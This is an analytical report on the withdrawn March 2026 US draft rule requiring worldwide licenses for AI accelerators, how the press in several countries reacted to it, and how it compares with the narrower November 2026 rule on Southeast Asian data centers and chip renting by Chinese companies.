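Vietnamese readers were still getting good news about US chip curbs on March 4, the day before the draft became public. WTO Center's *US easing curbs opens new chapter for Viet Nam’s chip industry* (2026) relayed an article from the news site Rest of World, via the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV. It quoted Sujai Shivakumar of the think tank CSIS, who expected Vietnam to move from assembling chips to designing and manufacturing them. He thought Washington was clearing the way for Vietnam to buy high-end American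 chipmaking tools and software.

That article describes plans for factories and research offices. Viettel, a telecom group run by the Vietnamese military, had started building the country's first chip factory in January, with trial runs planned for 2027 and full operation in 2028. The American chip companies Qualcomm and Marvell had opened research centers, and the Dutch machine maker ASML was considering an official presence. The draft would not have applied to any of this, because it covered finished AI accelerators and not the tools for making chips.

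The draft rule would have affected companies that wanted to import accelerators for data centers in Vietnam, but the March 4 article names no such project. Viettel's factory could not have supplied the accelerators instead, because it is meant to produce 32-nanometer chips, while the most advanced chips now come from 2- or 3-nanometer processes.

Trump's promise to remove Vietnam from the list would have helped Vietnamese importers much less if the draft had taken effect. Vietnamese buyers need licenses for advanced accelerators because Vietnam is on the list, while Turkish buyers do not need them. The draft would have required licenses worldwide, regardless of the list. After removal, officials might have treated Vietnam as a friendlier destination when reviewing applications, but Vietnamese buyers would still have had to apply.

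The WTO Center returned to the subject on March 16, after the withdrawal, with Business Today's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule On Global AI Chip Exports* (2026). The article relays Reuters and does not mention Vietnam. The only conditions it describes applied above 200,000 chips, far more than any number in the reports on Vietnam.

Vietnamese outlets did look at the regional effects of a US rule in November. Dân trí warned in *Lệnh kiểm soát chip AI của Mỹ có thể ảnh hưởng* (2026) that new American controls could delay data center projects in Southeast Asia, interrupt equipment supplies and make it harder to raise money. The difference may be that the November rule was official, with a published text that local experts could study.

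### Korean share prices

On March 5, the KOSPI, Seoul's main share index, rose 9.63%, Samsung Electronics rose 11.61% and SK Hynix rose 11.19%, according to Bae (2026), in *KOSPI Closes Around 5,580 on Retail Dip-Buying; KOSDAQ Jumps 14.10%*. Trading had ended about 12 hours before Bloomberg's report.

The KOSPI fell 12.06% on March 4, its largest one-day fall on record. Asia Business Daily's *Plunged 12% on March 4, Soared 12% Early on March 5* (2026) attributed the fall to the war with Iran. Korea gets more than 70% of its imported oil from the Middle East. Korean shares had also risen 48% in the first two months of the year, so investors had large gains to lose.

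Bloomberg reported on the draft at about 3:35 am Korean time on Friday, March 6, several hours before trading began in Seoul. The KOSPI fell as much as 3.6% during the day but closed up 0.02%, while Samsung lost 1.77% and SK Hynix 1.81%. Financial News' *KOSPI Swings Over 200 Points in a Day, Ends Flat* (2026) attributed the early losses to oil prices and swings in the won, and did not mention the draft.

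Both memory makers therefore did about 1.8 percentage points worse than the Korean market on the one day when a reaction should have been visible. The draft could have contributed, but both shares had gained more than 11% the day before, and some investors may just have been taking profits. Hyundai Motor, which planned to buy 50,000 Nvidia accelerators, rose 0.91%.

Foreign investors sold a net 1.9 trillion won of KOSPI shares on March 6. This was close to their recent pace, as they had sold about 19 trillion won over the nine trading days to March 3, or 2.1 trillion a day, so the March 6 selling was not necessarily a response to news from abroad.

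The losses resumed on Monday, March 9. By then, Samsung's shares had fallen 20.7% and SK Hynix's 21.4% since the start of the war (Ang, 2026, *Oil worries and Iran war hammer Asian stocks*, Fortune). Any effect of the draft rule on Korean shares was small compared with that of the war.

### Korean buyers of Nvidia chips

Korea had more to lose as a buyer than most countries. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that Korean companies and the government would install more than 260,000 of its chips. That total is above the draft's top threshold of 200,000, but the draft applied the threshold to the chips a single company owned in a country. The table shows how NVIDIA (2025) divided the Korean total.

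| Buyer | Planned chips | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Government program, run with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao | Up to 50,000 | Computing for research institutes, startups and AI companies |
| Samsung Electronics | Over 50,000 | Chip manufacturing and robots |
| SK Group | Over 50,000 | Chip research and production, cloud services |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving cars and factories |
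| Naver Cloud | Over 60,000 | AI services for companies, including shipbuilders |

Naver Cloud, the largest buyer, would have reached about 30% of the threshold with its own order. Even if it had also owned every chip in the government program, its total would have been about 110,000. Measured in GB300s, the draft's unit, the total would probably have been lower, because some of the chips are RTX PRO 6000s, which are much less powerful.

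Because the chips were divided among several buyers, Korea would have avoided a large matching investment in the United States even without an exemption for allies. A single Korean company with 260,000 GB300s would have had to invest about $20.5 billion there, assuming a matching ratio of 1 and the installed price of $79,000 per chip used earlier.

All five projects would still have needed preclearance and licenses, according to Bloomberg. Because every buyer in the table wanted fewer than 100,000 chips, the Korean government might also have had to give assurances to Washington, according to the Reuters account that TrendForce relayed on March 6. The assurances provision was probably more important for Korea than the investment condition that dominated the headlines.

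A government-to-government agreement might not have been hard for a close ally to get, and a single agreement might have covered all the Korean buyers. But their projects would then have depended on the same negotiation. A tariff dispute between Seoul and Washington, for example, could have stalled both Samsung's order and Hyundai's.

The wait for licenses would have been the main cost. Under the assumptions above for a Polish operator, a six-month delay costs between $2,200 and $11,700 per GB300. That is $110 million to $585 million for 50,000 chips, and roughly $0.6 billion to $3 billion for all 260,000. Few Korean buyers would have faced costs near the upper figure, which assumes an operator has paid for chips it cannot use.

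These estimates also assume that every shipment is late. But Nvidia's announcement describes a build-up over several years, and the government program was to start with 13,000 chips. Buyers who order in stages can apply for the next license while they install the previous delivery. The delay would have hurt most at the start, when every buyer needed its first approval from a new system that BIS had never run for Korea.

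Korea would also have lost a relative advantage. In January 2025, Asia Business Daily's *US AI Chip Export Restrictions... A Boon for Korea's GPU Acquisition* presented Biden's diffusion rule as good news for Korea, which had struggled to get enough Nvidia chips. It said limits on sales to Southeast Asia and India might free up chips for Korea, including for its planned National AI Computing Center. Under the 2026 draft, Korean and Indian buyers would have applied on the same terms, so Korea could no longer have counted on priority.

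When the Trump administration announced the end of the diffusion rule in May 2025, Kim Yang-pang of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade called the decision largely political and expected stricter controls to return. He said that "premature optimism is ill-advised", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's AI chip export controls could go either way for Korea* (2025). The draft rule matched his forecast ten months later, but Commerce then withdrew it.

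### Samsung and SK Hynix as memory suppliers

Samsung and SK Hynix also sell memory for the chips the draft covered. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. The two Korean companies supply it to Nvidia and AMD, so their sales depend on how many accelerators Nvidia and AMD ship worldwide and very little on which country the accelerators go to.

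Sales in the United States, driven largely by Nvidia, made up nearly 70% of SK Hynix's total, according to *Nvidia Export Curbs Cloud South Korea’s Chip Outlook, Fueling China’s AI Ambitions* (2026), a March 18 article in The Diplomat republished by QOSHE. Any lasting disruption to Nvidia's worldwide shipments could therefore threaten SK Hynix's growth. This warning applies less directly to the March draft because the article is about American limits on sales to China, which shut off most of a large market.

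A license delay could hurt Korean buyers without hurting Korean suppliers. If Naver had to wait six months for 10,000 accelerators while chips were scarce, Nvidia would sell them to an American cloud company instead, and SK Hynix would sell the same amount of memory. SK Hynix would lose sales only if no other customer wanted the chips, or if uncertainty about licenses made companies around the world build fewer data centers.

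Matching investment could even have increased memory sales if foreign operators had kept their plans at home and added data centers in the United States to satisfy the US government, because they would have bought more accelerators in total. Operators with fixed budgets would instead have moved some of their chips to the United States, with no gain for the memory makers.

The Korea JoongAng Daily article from 2025 makes a similar connection for a looser policy, saying that Samsung and SK Hynix could benefit if relaxed controls led to more orders. It also described a risk for Korean companies that design their own AI chips. One of them, Rebellions, was supplying chips to the Saudi oil company Aramco, which had invested 20 billion won in it, and would face more competition if more Nvidia chips went to the Gulf. By the same reasoning, the 2026 draft could have helped Rebellions, because foreign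 buyers who disliked American licenses would have had a reason to consider Korean chips.

The Korean government had distinguished between accelerators and memory before. In January 2026 Washington announced a plan to adjust chip imports, and the Korean trade ministry expected the first phase to have little effect on Korean companies because it targeted a narrow list of products such as Nvidia's H200. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that chipmakers told the ministry they were more worried about the uncertain terms of a second phase. That plan concerned imports into the United States, so it is weak evidence of the draft's likely effect on Korean buyers of accelerators.

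Korean politicians were also worried about the memory business for other reasons in early March. On the morning of March 5, before anyone in Seoul could have read Bloomberg's report, Financial News' *Concerns Grow Over ‘Semiconductor Shock’ from US Tariffs and Iran War* (2026) described fears that American tariffs, the Iran war and AI data center delays would end the boom in chip sales. Later worries in Korea about data center delays are therefore not evidence of a reaction to the draft.

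### Turkey, India and Taiwan

Turkey is a member of NATO, but the diffusion rule put it in the middle tier, with a quota, rather than among the 18 close allies. In practice, a Turkish data center could still import accelerators without a license.

The draft would have worsened that practical position. A Turkish company that wanted 5,000 GB300s would have needed preclearance and then a license, on the same terms as a German competitor. Unlike the diffusion rule, the draft would not have set a fixed national quota or put Turkey at a disadvantage to the closest American allies. The press accounts do not describe how officials would have judged applications, so they could still have treated Turkish ones less favorably. Turkish forecasts about local data centers are hard to document, so it is unclear whether the Turkish industry saw the draft as a threat or an opportunity.

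The Indian site Republic World ran a Reuters story on March 14 that described the withdrawal as the administration's "latest backpedalling" on AI exports. It explained the thresholds and how they differed from Biden's tiers, but did not estimate what either system would have meant for Indian companies. The earlier Indian report from Asianet Newsable had concentrated on Nvidia's and AMD's share prices.

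TrendForce's article of March 6 is a typical early report from Taiwan. It combines the Reuters and Bloomberg accounts and gives the source of each provision, so readers can easily see where the accounts differ, but it quotes no Taiwanese company or official. Taiwan's interests resemble Korea's. Taiwan would have lost unrestricted access to AI chips as a buyer, while its manufacturers, such as Foxconn, depend on how many servers Nvidia's customers order worldwide.

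### Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia

Companies in Southeast Asia buy Nvidia chips and rent them to customers who may be in China. Renting lets a Chinese company avoid the 2023 ban on shipments to its foreign subsidiaries, because the chips' owner is not Chinese. For instance, a company based in Singapore buys chips and installs them in Malaysia. The chips stay there, and the Chinese customer uses them over the internet.

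Fudan University's analysis uses Megaspeed as its example. The company, founded in 2023, bought chips through Malaysian subsidiaries, put them in local data centers and rented the computing power to foreign customers. In under three years it became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The analysis places the rental business in a grey area of US export rules. Megaspeed also faces separate allegations that it smuggled chips into China.

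Tracking the chips does not solve the problem of remote renting, because a location check can confirm that a processor is still in Malaysia even when the person using it is in Shenzhen. Customers can also hide their location by routing their connection through other countries. The monitoring the draft required for small exempt orders would therefore have helped more against smuggling than against renting, unless it also covered who used the chips.

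For larger orders, the draft's disclosure conditions would have let officials ask who the buyer's customers were. An operator in Malaysia with many Chinese customers might then have had to choose between those customers and its next shipment of chips, rather than just wait longer for it. The reported text did not cover chips already installed there, so existing rental contracts could presumably have continued.

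The same questions could have helped operators without Chinese customers. They would have had an easier case to make to BIS, and could perhaps have obtained some of the chips that their competitors could no longer get.

At the end of the year, Chinese companies were still seeking to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, especially Malaysia, the Vietnamese business site VnEconomy reported in *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tìm cách lách lệnh hạn chế chip AI* (Trọng Hoàng, 2026). Malaysia had drawn a series of large investments in data centers and cloud services. When Washington introduced licenses for five countries in November, Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, said he expected weaker demand for AI computing in the region's data centers, according to a Korean news report, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

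### Digital sovereignty in Germany and Britain

European trade publications expressed more concern about who would control chips than about their price. The issue was digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run the computing systems it depends on without another country's permission. Many governments were paying for data centers on their own territory for this reason, and called this sovereign AI.

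Capacity argued on March 6 that the draft would require Washington's approval before governments could build some AI programs meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology companies. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI programs, much of it for Nvidia hardware. The article also predicted longer waits, but it quotes no operator or government.

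All About Industries, from the German publisher Vogel, similarly concluded that a country's ability to build data centers would come to depend on "political goodwill in Washington" as well as on money, electricity and land. It said construction could continue with more bureaucracy if officials granted licenses quickly, but investment plans would become much more complicated if they delayed or bargained hard. It discussed companies and countries in general and named no German project at risk.

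Unnamed critics in the German article warned that licenses could become a bargaining tool. Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden who later joined the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the same criticism publicly. According to Fudan University, he thought the draft could help keep technology from spreading to the wrong places, but he found the worldwide requirement too broad and suspected that the administration wanted leverage over allies.

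One reply to the sovereignty argument is that European data centers already depended on American chips and would have continued to without the draft. Washington could also impose a license requirement on Germany at any time, as it had shown by writing one for most of the world in the diffusion rule, which was never enforced. At Nscale's European sites, the dependence went beyond chips. The sites were to serve Microsoft, so an American company would have used their computing power whatever BIS decided.

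The reply is only partly convincing. Depending on Nvidia is different from depending on the US government, because Nvidia makes money when it sells a chip to a German company and has little reason to refuse, while government officials may have other aims. A license system would also have made a power that Washington rarely used against allies a routine step in every large project.

American officials have no general right to enter a data center in Germany, so an inspection would have needed consent from the operator and probably from the German government. An operator that refused could have lost its license. Inspectors could count servers and check serial numbers without exposing customers' data, but reviewing who rents the machines and what they run on them would be much more intrusive. How much sovereignty Europe would have lost therefore depends on details of the inspections that neither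 Bloomberg nor Reuters reported.

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* called the draft considerably stricter than Biden's rule, which is true at least for allies such as Germany and Britain.

### The Fudan University analysis

The longest foreign analysis came from China, although the draft would hardly have changed China's own access to chips. Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University published it on March 24, eleven days after the draft's withdrawal. They wrote mainly about other countries and concluded that the United States wanted to design the chips, set the rules and collect the profits, while everyone else used American computing power on American terms.

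Much of the analysis was about how the reported conditions would have worked in practice. Yao and Li expected the exemption for small orders to work as a license exception with strict checks. A buyer might have had to show that it was in business before October 2022, where its money came from and whether it had owners in China or other countries under an arms embargo. They also thought Washington might require chips that report their location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would. With that requirement, a university in Europe could have lost its exemption by moving its servers without permission.

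They point to a further legal risk, General Prohibition 10. This existing US rule bars anyone from dealing in a controlled product if they know, or have reason to know, that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A maintenance company that serviced improperly moved chips could therefore face penalties along with the owner. By requiring licenses almost everywhere, the draft would have created many more ways for an ordinary buyer in an allied country to break the law.

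For larger orders, Yao and Li expected operators to have to disclose who rents their computing power and even the design of the AI models running on it. They thought cloud companies that refused to identify their customers might get no chips, while those that agreed might lose their customers' trust. They described data centers under such supervision as US "enclaves" on foreign soil.

These consequences are possible, but the public accounts of the draft do not establish them. The checks on owners, the location reports and the model designs come from existing BIS guidance, a bill in Congress or Yao and Li's reading. Nearly all of their 21 references are to US agencies, American think tanks and international news organizations. Yao and Li add a legal interpretation and a political argument, but no evidence from foreign data center operators.

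This coverage also goes beyond the reported terms on matching investment. It compares the condition to a system in which countries pay for access to chips by sending capital back to the United States, which leaves out what investors might have earned on their American data centers. It also follows Bloomberg's stricter account, in which the investment was mandatory.

The analysis lists "market pressure" and coordination problems in Washington among the reasons for the withdrawal. But Nvidia's shares had recovered their losses before Commerce withdrew the draft, so disagreement within the administration is a better explanation than market pressure.

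Yao and Li forecast that in the long term the world will split into two AI industries, one around the United States and another that other countries develop because they have no choice. They expected allies such as Japan and South Korea to depend more on American rules, and poorer countries to get less computing power. The slow progress of Huawei's offer in the Gulf suggests that a second industry was not ready to replace Nvidia in 2026, though the forecast concerns a longer period. The effect on poorer countries is also uncertain. Many of their projects would have been small enough for the simpler review, and according to press accounts the draft had no national quotas. But a government with little to offer Washington could have done badly when negotiating a larger order.

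### How the forecasts compare

The table sets each country's access to chips beside what its press, or foreign writers on its behalf, expected from the draft.

| Country | License needed in practice before the draft | Under the diffusion rule | What the coverage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Yes | Quota | Hope for better access to US technology on the day before the report; no local forecast about the draft (WTO Center; Business Today) |
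| South Korea | No | No limit | Market report blames oil and the currency, not the draft (Financial News) |
| Turkey | No | Quota | No documented forecast |
| Taiwan | No | No limit | Relays Bloomberg and Reuters (TrendForce) |
| India | No | Quota | Relays the withdrawal (Reuters) |
| Germany | No | No limit | More bureaucracy, possible delay, dependence on Washington (All About Industries) |
| United Kingdom | No | No limit | Longer waits and less digital sovereignty (Capacity) |
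| China | Yes | Exports refused | Greater dependence for allies, less access for poorer countries (Fudan University) |

Delay was the most common forecast. It is also the best supported, because licenses for the UAE had already taken months. No article in the table gives a local estimate of higher costs. Yao and Li expected countries to send large sums to the United States but did not calculate how much any operator would lose.

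No country's press presented the 2026 draft as an advantage. The favorable Korean article about a better supply of chips concerned Biden's diffusion rule, which favored Korea over its neighbors. Middle-tier countries had the most reason to see the draft as an improvement over that rule, but it had never limited their purchases in practice. A buyer in Mumbai or Istanbul who compared the draft with the previous week's conditions would have seen only new requirements.

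The Gulf states might have gained relative to their competitors. The UAE had already accepted American security conditions and promised to invest in the United States, and under the draft its largest competitors would have had to do the same. The advantage would have been modest because the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses, and few competitors were planning sites large enough to trigger the investment condition.

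The number of countries where the story appeared is a poor measure of alarm. Republic World, Business Today and TrendForce all relied on the same Bloomberg and Reuters reporting, so their articles show how widely the news spread but don't independently confirm it. Details that appeared in all three, such as the 200,000-chip threshold, were only as reliable as that reporting.

Articles from these two weeks are also a weak guide to companies' plans. An operator that depended on Nvidia and might soon need a license from Commerce had good reason to keep quiet, and the draft was public for only eight days before its withdrawal. Some buyers may have hurried to place orders or started looking for other suppliers without telling a reporter. Order dates and license applications would show this much better than newspaper forecasts, but companies rarely publish them.

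## What Washington did next, and which forecasts held

The March draft never took effect, so nobody can test most forecasts of its effect on buyers. In November 2026 Washington issued a much narrower rule, which requires licenses for AI chips going to five more countries and apparently has no investment condition. Ten days after BIS filed it, the press reported that Nvidia had stopped server shipments to four of the five. The reported halt supports the March warnings about delay, at least for countries where US officials suspect smuggling.

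### The withdrawal

Commerce gave no public reason for withdrawing the draft on March 13. Bloomberg reported that the notice on the budget office's website recorded only the end of the review and the withdrawal. A US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft" and that all the discussions reported earlier had been preliminary. A former official suspected a split within the administration.

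These explanations are compatible, since a text can stay preliminary because departments cannot agree on it. A split between departments fits the known facts well, as the draft was in its sixth version and the White House had disowned it the day it became public. But the claim of a split is one unnamed person's opinion, given within hours of the event.

After the withdrawal, Chemical Facility Security News expected a revised version soon. Reuters noted that Commerce had promised the previous spring to replace the Biden rule with a much simpler one and had published nothing since. Nvidia and AMD appear to have said as little about the withdrawal as about the draft.

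Commerce had only withdrawn an unpublished draft from review. Tom's Hardware's headline wrongly said that the government "revokes" a controversial export rule, a term that applies only to rules in force. The only worldwide license requirement on the books was Biden's diffusion rule, which Commerce had never enforced and which remained there for eight months after the March draft was withdrawn. In practice, a German data center operator needed no license either before Bloomberg's report or after the withdrawal.

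### Smaller steps from March to August

On March 16, Commerce issued a call for export packages under its American AI Exports Program. The call promoted exports and did not change the license requirements.

On May 31, BIS issued guidance on export controls for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Sellers need a license to ship advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series or AMD's MI350X, to any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is outside China. That had supposedly been the rule since 2023. But according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), a gap in enforcement may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without a license for 18 months, and Trump officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed.

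The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule roughly eighteen months before the guidance. The doubt may have arisen after Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. Morrison Foerster notes that companies then could not be sure whether the parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied.

The guidance did not cover renting, so a Malaysian company could still install chips without a license and rent them to Chinese customers.

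In July BIS dropped the license requirement for much of the UAE's AI industry, and in August the press reported that officials were preparing a narrower replacement for the diffusion rule. When the replacement appeared, the law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### What the November rule requires

Eighteen months after Commerce promised a replacement, BIS filed the new rule on Monday, November 16. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which means it applied before the public could comment. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send objections.

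The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation, and it suggests that Commerce no longer controlled the subject, or at least wanted others to answer for the result. It also fits the former official's account of a divided administration in March. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, which agencies adopted under an executive order.

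The rule has two main license requirements. One applies to advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the shipments. Microsoft could therefore expand a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

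The other requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Sellers need a license if they know the chips will go to such a data center. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the restricted data centers as located in the embargoed countries, but the requirement depends on where the customers are headquartered. A data center in Germany is covered if it rents enough computing power to a Chinese company.

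The rule sets the limit at 12 million TPP, the unit of computing power that the diffusion rule also used. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, that is roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100s, and fewer GB300s. Under the diffusion rule a buyer in a middle-tier country could have bought more than twice as much without a license. Several other provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Operators must add up the computing power of data centers that they have linked to work as one.
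- An operator that starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips needs a license at that point.
- Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".
- Data centers and chip sellers must check who owns or controls their customers, including indirectly.

Officials will decide these applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on a shopping site or social network. Morrison Foerster adds that the data center control doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix sell to Nvidia.

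A third part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories to show that a chip they produce for a designer in certain countries falls outside the controls. In practice, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC now need a license for chips designed in China or the four Southeast Asian countries, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). The press accounts of the March draft describe nothing similar.

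Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions matching investment or conditions that rise with the size of an order. If the rule had an investment condition, it would be strange for both to omit it. The limit of 12 million TPP does depend on size, but it counts only the computing power that Chinese and other restricted companies receive. An operator without such customers could buy 200,000 GB300s for a site in Germany without exceeding it.

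### The March draft and the November rule compared

| | Draft rule (March 2026) | November 2026 rule | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never published; withdrawn on March 13 | In force since November 19 | Bloomberg; Morrison Foerster |
| Where licenses would become necessary | Almost everywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Bloomberg; BIS |
| Close allies such as Germany and Japan | License, with conditions that depend on the size of the order | No license, unless the data center serves Chinese or other restricted companies above the limit | Tom's Hardware; Morrison Foerster |
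| American companies' sites abroad | Same licenses as foreign competitors | Exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports | Capacity; BIS |
| Investment in the United States | A condition, or one of two options, from about 200,000 chips | None in the published summaries | Reuters; BIS |
| Foreign governments | Assurances to Washington for larger orders | Possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion | Reuters; BIS |
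| Renting to Chinese companies | Disclosure of the buyer's business; no specific limit in the press accounts | License above 12 million TPP | Tom's Hardware; Morrison Foerster |

The November rule is far less restrictive for most of the world. The hypothetical Polish operator with 20,000 GB300s, which would have needed preclearance and a license under the draft, needs neither under the November rule, provided it does not rent a significant share of the chips to Chinese companies.

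A small buyer in Singapore may be worse off than under the draft, which would have put an order of 500 GB300s through a simple review and might have exempted it. The November summaries describe no exemption for small orders, so the same buyer apparently needs a full license.

### Shares in November

Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to the market's reaction to the November rule because Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive a few days earlier. He left after reports of an affair with a woman linked to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips. Nvidia's shares fell 13% at the start of trading on November 12 and then recovered some of the loss, according to CNA's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026). The initial drop was more than four times Nvidia's loss on March 6. By November 28 Huang had returned and the company had steadied, although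 The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) described export controls and congressional investigations as a continuing burden.

According to the German market report *China-Schlupfloch* (2026), Nvidia's shares gave up most of an early gain on November 26, when the press reported that the company had halted shipments to Southeast Asia. The New York exchanges were closed that day for Thanksgiving, so the fall presumably came from a small number of trades in Europe. AMD's reaction is even harder to trace because coverage of the rule focused on Asian companies.

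Those companies fell sharply on November 17, the first Asian trading day after the filing. Latiff and Kok (2026), in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*, listed more than a dozen of them, and International Business Times' *Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Hits Asian Stocks. Nvidia Partner Tumbles Nearly 10%* (2026) added the two with the largest losses:

- nearly 20% for MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that work on data center infrastructure;
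- nearly 10% for YTL Power, Nvidia's partner in Malaysia, and 8% for its parent company;
- more than 5% for several suppliers in Japan and Taiwan, including Furukawa Electric and Delta Electronics;
- about 4% for Frontken and Frencken, which serve the chip industry from Malaysia and Singapore.

Most of these prices are from around midday, so closing prices may differ. The Megaspeed affair had also drawn attention to the region's data centers the week before, and investors may already have sold some shares in expectation of new controls. Still, shares in companies that build data centers fell 10% to 20% on the first trading day after a rule about data centers, which is much better evidence of an effect than anything in the March prices.

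The contrast with March may come from what the companies own. If Nvidia cannot ship a chip to Malaysia, it can sell it to an American cloud company, at least while chips are scarce, but a company that builds data centers in Johor cannot move them to Texas. For the same reason, the March draft might have hurt European data center companies more than Nvidia, but investors had little cause to sell those companies' shares because the White House had already disowned the draft.

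### Governments and data center operators

On the morning of November 17, Singapore's ministries told the press that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and contacting US officials about its scope. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using the country to get around other countries' export controls. Most chips sold to customers in Singapore are delivered elsewhere. In February 2025 the government said that these customers accounted for 22% of Nvidia's sales but that only 1% of the chips arrived there.

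Malaysia had more data centers at stake. It approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of its total approved investment. On November 24, Washington added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that the Malaysian trade ministry responded by having data center operators told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The ministry did not publicly challenge the American decision.

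Nvidia had the strongest effect on operators. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on three sources, that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with Nvidia's chips, had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that their orders would not ship. Nvidia declined to comment. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites a separate industry source who described the halt as temporary. The reports do not explain whether the halt also applied to American buyers, who are exempt from the license, or why Brazil was not included.

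Banks also became more careful. Yicai Global describes a company that has a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese customers. When the company asked to extend its loans, the lenders delayed the decision, citing due diligence. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not left. He said projects that depend on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money.

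How much the region will lose depends largely on how much of its capacity serves China, and estimates of that share vary widely. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts it at roughly 32% to 63%. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". If the lower estimate also holds for future projects, losing half would mean losing every project linked to China and many others.

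The same manager said operators sometimes contract for more electricity than they need so they can fix the price early, and accept a penalty if they do not use it. His figure for lost capacity therefore includes some that would never have existed. The rule also exempts American companies' own sites from the five-country requirement, and the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026.

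Garcia Herrero, an economist, is more pessimistic because she thinks the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Malaysia's figures support her. Its 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of 200 megawatts each. At the density of Nscale's Texas campus, a site of that size could hold about 87,000 GB300s, more than a hundred times the limit. Many of these data centers do ordinary cloud work with few AI chips, but a large AI site could easily exceed the limit with a single Chinese customer.

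### How the March forecasts turned out

The table marks a forecast as untestable if it described what would happen once the draft was in force. The withdrawal does not prove such a forecast wrong.

| Forecast in March 2026 | Who made it | What happened by early December | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce might change or shelve the draft | Bloomberg; Alper and Nellis | Commerce withdrew it eight days later | Borne out |
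| Washington would not return to the diffusion rule | Commerce | BIS repealed it in November | Borne out |
| The Gulf agreements might become general policy | Commerce | The UAE kept its investment commitment, but the November summaries mention none for other countries | Not borne out |
| A revised draft would follow soon | Chemical Facility Security News | A very different rule appeared after eight months | Not borne out |
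| Reviews by order size would remain part of US strategy | Fudan University | The November summaries contain no such tiers | Not borne out |
| Cloud companies would have to identify their customers | Fudan University | The November rule requires checks on customers' ownership | Borne out, through a different rule |
| AI chips would cost foreign buyers twice as much | Tom's Hardware | The investment condition never took effect | Untestable |
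| Data center projects would face longer waits | Capacity; All About Industries | Nvidia halted shipments to four countries under the November rule | Untestable for the draft |
| American cloud companies would need the same licenses abroad as competitors | Capacity | The November rule exempts them in the five countries | Untestable for the draft |
| Officials would use licenses as leverage over allies | Rasgon; Khan | No allied buyer ever had to apply under the draft | Untestable |
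| Buyers would look for other suppliers | Martindale | Some operators in Southeast Asia may do so under the November rule | Untestable for the draft |
| The world would split into two AI industries | Fudan University | Too early to judge | Untestable |

The forecast of delay has the best support, although the November rule is an imperfect substitute for the draft. BIS chose the five countries because it suspected smuggling there, and Nvidia was already under investigation over Megaspeed, so the company had good reason to stop all shipments until its lawyers had studied the rule. It would probably have been less cautious about a sale to Deutsche Telekom. But the draft would have sent applications to BIS from nearly every country at once, so the queue might have been much longer. The two-week halt in shipments is also weak evidence of how long a license takes. The first good evidence will come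 when BIS decides the applications from data centers facing the February deadline.

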